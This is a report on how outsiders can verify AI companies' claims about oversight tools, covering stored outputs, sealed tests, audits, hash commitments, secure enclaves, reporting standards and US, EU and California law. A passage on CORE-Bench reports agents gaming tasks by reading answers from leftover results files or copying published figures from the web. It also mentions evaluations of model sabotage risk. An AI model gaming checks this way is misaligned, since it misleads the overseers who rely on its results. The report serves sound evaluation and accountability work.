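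The best solution is for the company to keep a frozen version of the tool working for researchers after customers have moved to a newer one. It could promise to do this for two years, for instance. The old version needs hardware and someone to maintain it, and it may have security flaws that the company has since fixed in newer versions. But the company can limit access to researchers and restrict the tool to reviewing study items.

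Stored outputs are a cheaper substitute. The guidelines note that for closed models, reproducibility depends on logs, prompts and metadata. If the package includes every comment the tool made, a surprising amount of the work can go ahead without the tool:

| Question | Are stored outputs enough? |
|---|---|
| Do the published figures follow from the data? | Yes, with the reviewers' judgments |
| Were the tool's comments correct? | Yes |
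| Would other graders score the reviews differently? | Yes, with the original reviews |
| Do the same comments help other reviewers? | Yes, if reviewers only read them |
| Do they help reviewers who can ask the tool questions? | No |
| Would the tool produce equally good comments again? | Only if the company stored several runs |
| Does the tool work on other tasks? | No |

The fourth question is the one most people care about, and another team could use OpenAI's 2022 records to investigate it. Stored outputs cannot answer the last question at all. A company could choose 50 items on which its tool does unusually well, publish every output, and still pass every check in the table except the one that requires the tool.

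Storing several runs matters because most AI models give somewhat different answers each time. A hypothetical tool with a 60% chance of finding the error in any given item would, in a single run over 50 items, have a recall with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. The company could publish 67% after a lucky run or 53% after an unlucky one. Averaging five runs would cut the standard deviation to about 3 points. If the tool always finds some errors and never finds others, the variation will be smaller, but outsiders need more than one run to see that.

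Stored outputs also help when a company wants to study a new version of its tool. For example, an original study might find a gain of 10 points, and a later study with the new version and new reviewers might find 9. If the later study also gives some reviewers the old version's stored comments on the same items, it might find that these now add only 4 points. The new version is then 5 points better than the old one, and the new reviewers evidently get less out of the old comments, perhaps because they are more skilled. Without the old comments, the company would have missed this improvement. Comparing the two versions is fair only if the new one has not trained on the items.

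### Letting AI agents rerun the analysis

Rerunning someone else's code is tedious because files are missing or the software it needs has changed. AI agents have become good at this. Each task in the CORE-Bench benchmark requires an agent to get a published paper's code running and report particular results from it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark, and that the next four solved 97.4%.

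They also measured whether agents save people time. Five researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, 25 with an agent running GPT-5.4 and 25 by hand. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long. The true saving was probably larger, because five manual attempts and no attempts with an agent reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of its 25 attempts, the agent needed no human help after someone started it.

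All five researchers also co-wrote the paper, so they knew what the study was about and may have wanted a particular result. The study measured time but had no verified answers for checking whether each reproduction was right. It also included only papers that needed less than about 45 minutes of computing. Still, GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, so today's agents may save more time than those in the study did.

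An agent can report the right number without reproducing the result. Nadgir and colleagues had to repair or remove 20 tasks in the original benchmark because agents could take shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file that the authors had left in the folder. Another agent couldn't find its data, so it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted one from the wrong experiment. The agents' confidence didn't help in spotting such cases. On average they put their chance of being right at 32%, though they were right 93% of the time, and they were no more confident about their correct answers than about their wrong ones.

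A company that expects outsiders to use agents should therefore keep its published results out of the folder with the data and code. Outsiders should turn off the agent's web access once it has installed the software it needs, and should read the log of what it did.

The savings apply only to the least demanding of the three checks. Agents can run a reanalysis too, if someone decides which alternatives are worth trying. But a replication with 40 reviewers and 1,000 hours of reviewing will still take 1,000 hours, because its purpose is to see what people do. Agents could help most before publication. A company can give its package to an agent that has never seen the study and ask it to regenerate every figure in the announcement. If the agent gets stuck on a missing file or an undocumented exclusion, an outsider probably would too, and the people who know the answer still work at the company.

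## Checking a claim when the data cannot be published

AI companies often keep parts of a replication package private, usually citing user privacy, proprietary code, security, the risk of test items leaking, or competition. Each of these can justify withholding something, but Brundage and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on auditing AI companies, doubt that legitimate reasons come close to explaining how little the companies report about outside assessments.

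### What each reason covers

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the company can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| User privacy | Items and comments that contain users' conversations or files | Every judgment, with codes in place of the items |
| Proprietary code | The code, and comments that quote it | The number, size and source of the items, the codebook, and results by type of error |
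| Security | Bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and ways to get errors past the tool | Overall results now, and the items after the bugs are fixed |
| Leakage of test items | Items that the company will use again | A few examples now, and the rest when it retires the set |
| Competition | The tool's training methods and internal design | The version tested, the baselines and all the results |

Users' data and customers' code belong to someone else, so the company can't release them on its own authority. It can choose to release its own code, and it could draw some test items from projects it has already made public. The law may also limit what it can share. Export controls, for example, can restrict which foreign nationals see certain information.

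Security is often a reason to withhold data only temporarily. A description of an unfixed bug could help an attacker, but it is usually harmless once everyone has installed the fix. Tricks for getting errors past an oversight tool stay sensitive for longer, because they may also work on the next version.

Competition is the weakest reason for not publishing. A rival could learn something from a tool's training methods, but almost nothing from the number of reviewers or the width of a confidence interval. A company may also fear that a poor result will reduce sales, but customers need to know about it.

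OpenAI withheld the CriticGPT dataset because it had trained ChatGPT on the material. That reason doesn't justify withholding the number of contractors or the share of bugs they found.

A file of coded judgments lets outsiders recalculate the published figures and try other analyses. They still can't tell whether the errors in the answer key are real, or whether the company made up some of the records. To check either, someone outside the company has to see the secret material or test the tool on different material.

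### An outside body runs its own sealed test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on photos that are hidden from developers and everyone else, NIST's Patrick Grother says in AFCEA's *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers*. One round of tests, on software that developers submitted in 2018, used 30.2 million photos of 14.4 million people, according to Machine Design.

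The rules matter as much as the secrecy. Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, set out these for one part of the program:

- Developers submit compiled software without its source code, so they don't have to reveal how it works.
- The software may not communicate with the outside world or carry anything over from one image to the next.
- NIST does not adjust settings. A developer who wants to try two settings has to submit two entries.
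- After up to two initial entries, a developer may submit one every three months.
- NIST charges nothing and publishes the results of every entry that completes the test, under the developer's name.

NIST has since split the program in two and renamed it, but kept the procedures for taking part.

The limit on entries prevents developers from using luck to improve their scores. Suppose a company has 20 equally good versions of a tool, each with a 60% chance of finding each of 200 planted errors. If their scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 66%. A company that could enter without limit and publish only its best score would gain about six points without improving the tool. Under NIST's rules, it would need years to enter 20 versions, and everyone could see the other 19 scores.

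A sealed test proves that a specific piece of software achieved a certain score on items it could not have trained on. Readers still have to trust that NIST's photos resemble the ones they care about, and that the developer sells the version it submitted. The 2018 entries were prototypes. Like most tests of oversight tools, these tests also measure the software without a human reviewer.

For an oversight tool, the outside body would have to bring in people:

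1. It collects tasks and writes an answer key, and shows neither to the company.
2. The company supplies a fixed version of the tool, along with the training it gives customers.
3. The outside body recruits reviewers and randomly decides who works with the tool and who works without it. It also runs the tool alone.
4. It scores the reviews and publishes all the results.

A sealed test on other projects doesn't require the company to hand over users' data, private code or training methods. However, it can't confirm a figure the company measured on its own code. If OpenAI says its reviewer works well on OpenAI's pull requests, the test shows only whether the tool also works on those other projects.

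Large AI models are also harder to test because they usually run on their makers' servers. NIST can run face recognition software on its own computers and reuse the photos, but an outside body testing an AI model would normally have to send each item to the company. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. They also report that companies sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker one when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluators. The outside body would therefore need new items for every test and a written promise that the version won't change. It could also use ordinary customer accounts so that the company can't tell which requests are part of the test.

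### An auditor works on the company's premises

Someone has to see the company's data to check the company's own figure. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to do this without releasing the data. Auditors can work in the company's offices or on monitored, company-issued laptops, under agreements that make them liable for leaks. Companies already accept similar arrangements when they negotiate mergers. Each side lets a "clean team" see confidential records and keeps the team's members out of business decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

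In a study like the CriticGPT one, an auditor could rerun the analysis, check whether the plan predates the first review, and read the reviews the company excluded. The auditor could also have graders from outside the company's pool rescore some of the work.

An auditor can look for invented or altered data by tracing records back to their source, which takes little work. Suppose the company has 1,200 reviews and has altered 60 of them (5%). An auditor who picks 60 at random and compares each with the original has only about a 4% chance of missing every altered one. This check works only if the originals are authentic, and it can't reveal a study that the company left out of the records it showed the auditor.

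The auditing paper acknowledges that financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. Its proposed safeguards include protected channels for whistleblowers and a rule that auditors should draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The paper also defines four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two as not yet feasible.

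An audit is useful to the public only if the auditor says what it covered. For an invented code reviewer, the attestation might read:

> We worked at the company's offices from May 4 to May 8. We reran the analysis on all 1,200 reviews and obtained the published figures. We traced 60 randomly chosen reviews to the original records and found no discrepancies. Our own graders rescored 100 reviews and agreed with the company's graders on 91. We did not check whether the company had run other studies of the tool. The company paid us a fixed fee and had no power to change this statement.

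"Independently audited" would have been shorter, but readers would not have known that nobody looked for other studies.

### A fingerprint published in advance

Companies can keep a plan or task set secret and still prove that they haven't changed it since a certain date. They do this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint (64 characters with the widely used SHA-256). Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound function it is practically impossible to find another file with the same fingerprint.

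A company would use it like this:

1. It puts the plan, the items and the answer key into one file and adds a long random string.
2. It calculates the file's fingerprint and publishes it somewhere that other people keep dated copies, such as a public registry.
3. It runs the study and announces the result.
4. When it no longer needs to keep the items secret, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint again and compare it with the one in the registry.

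The random string prevents outsiders from working out the plan by guessing. Without it, if a short plan differed from a standard template only in which of five main outcomes it named, an outsider could write out all five versions, calculate their fingerprints and see which one matched.

A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed in exactly that form by that date, but not that the items were fair or that the company followed the plan. The company might also have run the study first, written a plan to suit the results, and then published the fingerprint. Someone independent, such as the firm that recruited the reviewers, would have to confirm when the study began.

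Companies could also cheat by publishing fingerprints of ten plans and later opening only the one that worked. The registry should therefore number each company's fingerprints and give each one a deadline for opening. Outsiders can then see when an unopened plan is overdue, even though they can't read it.

The company can reveal some items without waiting years. Before the study starts, it can fingerprint each item separately, adding a different random string to each. Once the results are out, a public lottery picks 20 of the 500 items, and the company reveals those. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the answer key from items the company didn't choose, while the other 480 remain secret.

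### Secure hardware that neither side can read

In a sealed test, the company may have to see the tasks, and in an audit, the auditor sees the company's data. A secure enclave could avoid both. This is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. A test could work as follows:

1. The company and the outside body agree on a test program, and both inspect its code.
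2. The hardware loads the program and issues a signed report that includes the program's fingerprint.
3. Each side checks the report. Only then does the company send the key that unlocks its model, and the outside body the key that unlocks its tasks.
4. The program runs the tool on the tasks, calculates the scores, and releases nothing else.

If the hardware works as its maker says, this proves that the agreed program produced those scores from that model and those tasks. The outside body never gets the model, and the company never sees the tasks.

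Both sides have to trust the hardware, and researchers have broken some earlier designs. The outside body also has to trust that the company loaded the model its customers use rather than a better one. And since no one can read the tool's comments, another model would have to grade them inside the enclave, with the error rates that make model grading risky.

The technique is still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on evaluations in secure enclaves. The trial covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

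A more basic limitation is that secure hardware can check how many errors an oversight tool finds alone, but not whether the tool helps people. Reviewers have to read the items and the tool's comments, and a person can't work inside an enclave. To test the tool with reviewers, either the company has to trust them with the material or the outside body has to use material that isn't secret.

### STREAM, a standard for reports with secret parts

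AI companies face a similar problem when they test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, because they want to show that they tested properly without publishing dangerous details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting such tests, developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting only its minimum requirement.

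Several of the criteria would suit a study of an oversight tool:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number of graders and how the company recruited them |
| Grading process | Summary of the instructions, and whether grading was blinded | Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between graders | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic, or a reason for not giving one |
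| A model as grader | Name of the model, and whether anyone compared its grades with people's | Changes made to the model, an example prompt, and its agreement with people |
| People used as a baseline | Number, qualifications and average score | Recruitment, a measure of uncertainty, and any differences from the test that the AI took |

By these standards, the CriticGPT paper would get at most half a point for describing its graders, because it doesn't report how many there were.

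Under STREAM, a company can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes that party's attestation. It can also redact parts of an example item, as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. A company that makes a code-review tool could publish a bug with the names and business logic removed, and show the full version to an outside engineer who attests that it is a realistic error.

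The value of an attestation depends on what the independent party did. Readers learn more from "We checked 50 entries in the answer key and found two mistakes" than from "We received the answer key", which could be true even if the party never opened it.

STREAM has two limitations here. First, it covers the quality of the report, not the test, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad study. Second, it applies to benchmarks, in which a model answers questions by itself. Its human baseline shows how well people do on the same questions, not how much better they do with AI.

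In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues give preliminary advice on studies that compare people with and without AI. A test of an oversight tool has the same basic design. Researchers they interviewed said that people often use AI less than expected. For example, people may not realize they can upload a photo of a failed experiment. Some studies therefore train participants to use AI, but if only the group with AI is trained, its members may also learn about the subject and do better for that reason. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both groups. They also recommend reporting what training participants had, how much they had used AI before, and which models they could use.

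### Evaluation Cards and the results nobody reports

Reporting standards apply to results that a company has decided to publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to show what is left out as well. It collects published AI test results in one database and marks the information missing from each. By June 2026, it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

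In the database, 96.5% of individual scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. For 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of them.

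The database collects many results automatically from leaderboards and other sources, so some of the missing settings may appear in documents it doesn't cover. Its field for a link to a pre-registered plan was empty for every benchmark, perhaps partly because the field is new.

A database like this can expose some kinds of selective reporting. If rival tools have scores on ten public code-review benchmarks and a company reports only seven, readers can see that three are missing, but not whether the company withheld poor results or never ran the tests. When a company uses a private task set, as is common for oversight tools, outsiders can't notice a missing result because they don't know the test exists. Only a list of all the company's studies, preferably one that an auditor has compared with internal records, would reveal the omission.

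### Outside reviews of safety reports in 2026

Outsiders have begun to review AI companies' safety reports using information that the public can't see. In one early case, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage the company's work. METR examined Anthropic's methods and evidence and saw an unredacted version of a relevant safety document, so it could say publicly whether the public version's redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues consider this review one of the first real audits of a leading AI company, although only at the lowest of their four levels. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download.

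Such access was still rare in January 2026, when the auditing paper appeared. Most evaluators had only the access ordinary customers had, and those with early access usually had a few weeks at most. Evaluators mainly tested what models can do and how they tend to behave, and paid less attention to whether safeguards, including oversight tools, work.

Governments are trying to make outside testing more consistent. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published best practices for third-party evaluators. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and, where feasible, share enough detail for others to repeat an evaluation. As the UK AI Security Institute explains, the Canadian piece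 allows "selective disclosure," or withholding details that could help someone misuse AI or contaminate later tests.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Outside reviewers can have full access and still produce a misleading report if the company has power over them. The company usually pays them, which gives them a reason to avoid criticizing it. Before Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and a critical audit would have put both fees at risk.

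A fixed fee prevents the company from paying more for a good result, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. Rules in other industries treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors of AI companies might struggle to stay below such limits because they have few potential clients. They also say that lead auditors shouldn't own shares in a company they audit, which rules out many former employees with the right expertise.

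Philanthropic funding solves only part of the problem, because an auditor who takes no money from a company still needs its permission to see the next model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. This would weaken the link between a company's payment and its audit results. But an industry body shouldn't also choose the auditors, because its members share an interest in lenient reports. Insurers might be better placed to pay and choose the auditors, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence yet on which arrangement works best.

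The company can also control what the public learns. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said that outside testers needed its approval to publish details of pre-release testing. OpenAI also had the final say on any excerpts from their work that it included in its own safety reports. It has since published more about these terms, so readers can at least see the limits that testers worked under.

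Companies do need a chance to correct mistakes and protect secrets. They can have that without a veto if the contract settles these points before the work starts:

- The auditor will publish its conclusions by a fixed date, whatever they are.
- The company may correct factual errors and ask for redactions, but only for reasons listed in the contract.
- The auditor decides on disputed redactions, or a named third party does.
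- The published version says how much is missing and whether it would change the conclusions.

Medtronic accepted the most important of these conditions when it paid for reviews of its bone-growth protein but let Yale choose the reviewers and gave up control over publication. NIST's face recognition tests go further, because a company can't withdraw a bad result after its software completes the test.

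### What the law already requires

#### Advertising claims in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Under a policy from the 1980s, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before advertising it. If an advertisement says that tests proved something, the company must have at least those tests.

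In 2025, the FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as over 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), tests showed that the underlying model was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained or tuned only for academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing text. The case was therefore partly about the choice of tasks, since accuracy on one kind of text is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

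Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0. Under the order, Workado may not make claims about its detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. According to the wording CyberScoop quotes, it needs that evidence both when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it, so an old test might not support a claim about an updated product. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. An AI company could easily do the same for an oversight tool, but the order binds only Workado.

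The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about how the company had trained and tested the model.

The FTC can also demand documents and testimony when it investigates a company, so it can examine evidence that the company won't publish.

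#### Safety rules in the European Union and California

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires companies that sign to assess risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, describe their safeguards, and report to the EU's AI Office. They must also arrange independent outside evaluations, unless they can't find qualified evaluators or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026.

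The European Commission can evaluate models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would give the Commission's evaluators access to a model's parameters and to everything the company's employees can see. This access could also let them examine an internal oversight tool.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks. A company may redact trade secrets and security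 details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

#### Two claims under the three sets of rules

| | "Reviewers find 60% more bugs with our tool" | "With our tool, our staff catch 80% of our model's attempts at serious sabotage" |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | In advertising, the company needs evidence first but usually doesn't have to publish it | The same applies if the company uses the claim to sell the model, but a claim in a research paper may not count as advertising |
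| EU code | Outside the code, unless the company relies on the tool to control a major risk | The company must justify the safeguard to the AI Office, but outside evaluators don't have to test it with reviewers |
| SB 53 | Outside the law | The statement must not be materially misleading if the sabotage could be catastrophic, but nobody outside has to test it |

The FTC could also object to a figure that is accurate but creates a false impression. The outcome of a dispute over OpenAI's claim that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time" would depend on what customers took "outperform" to mean. None of these rules clearly requires a company to publish the share of bugs found alongside such a figure.
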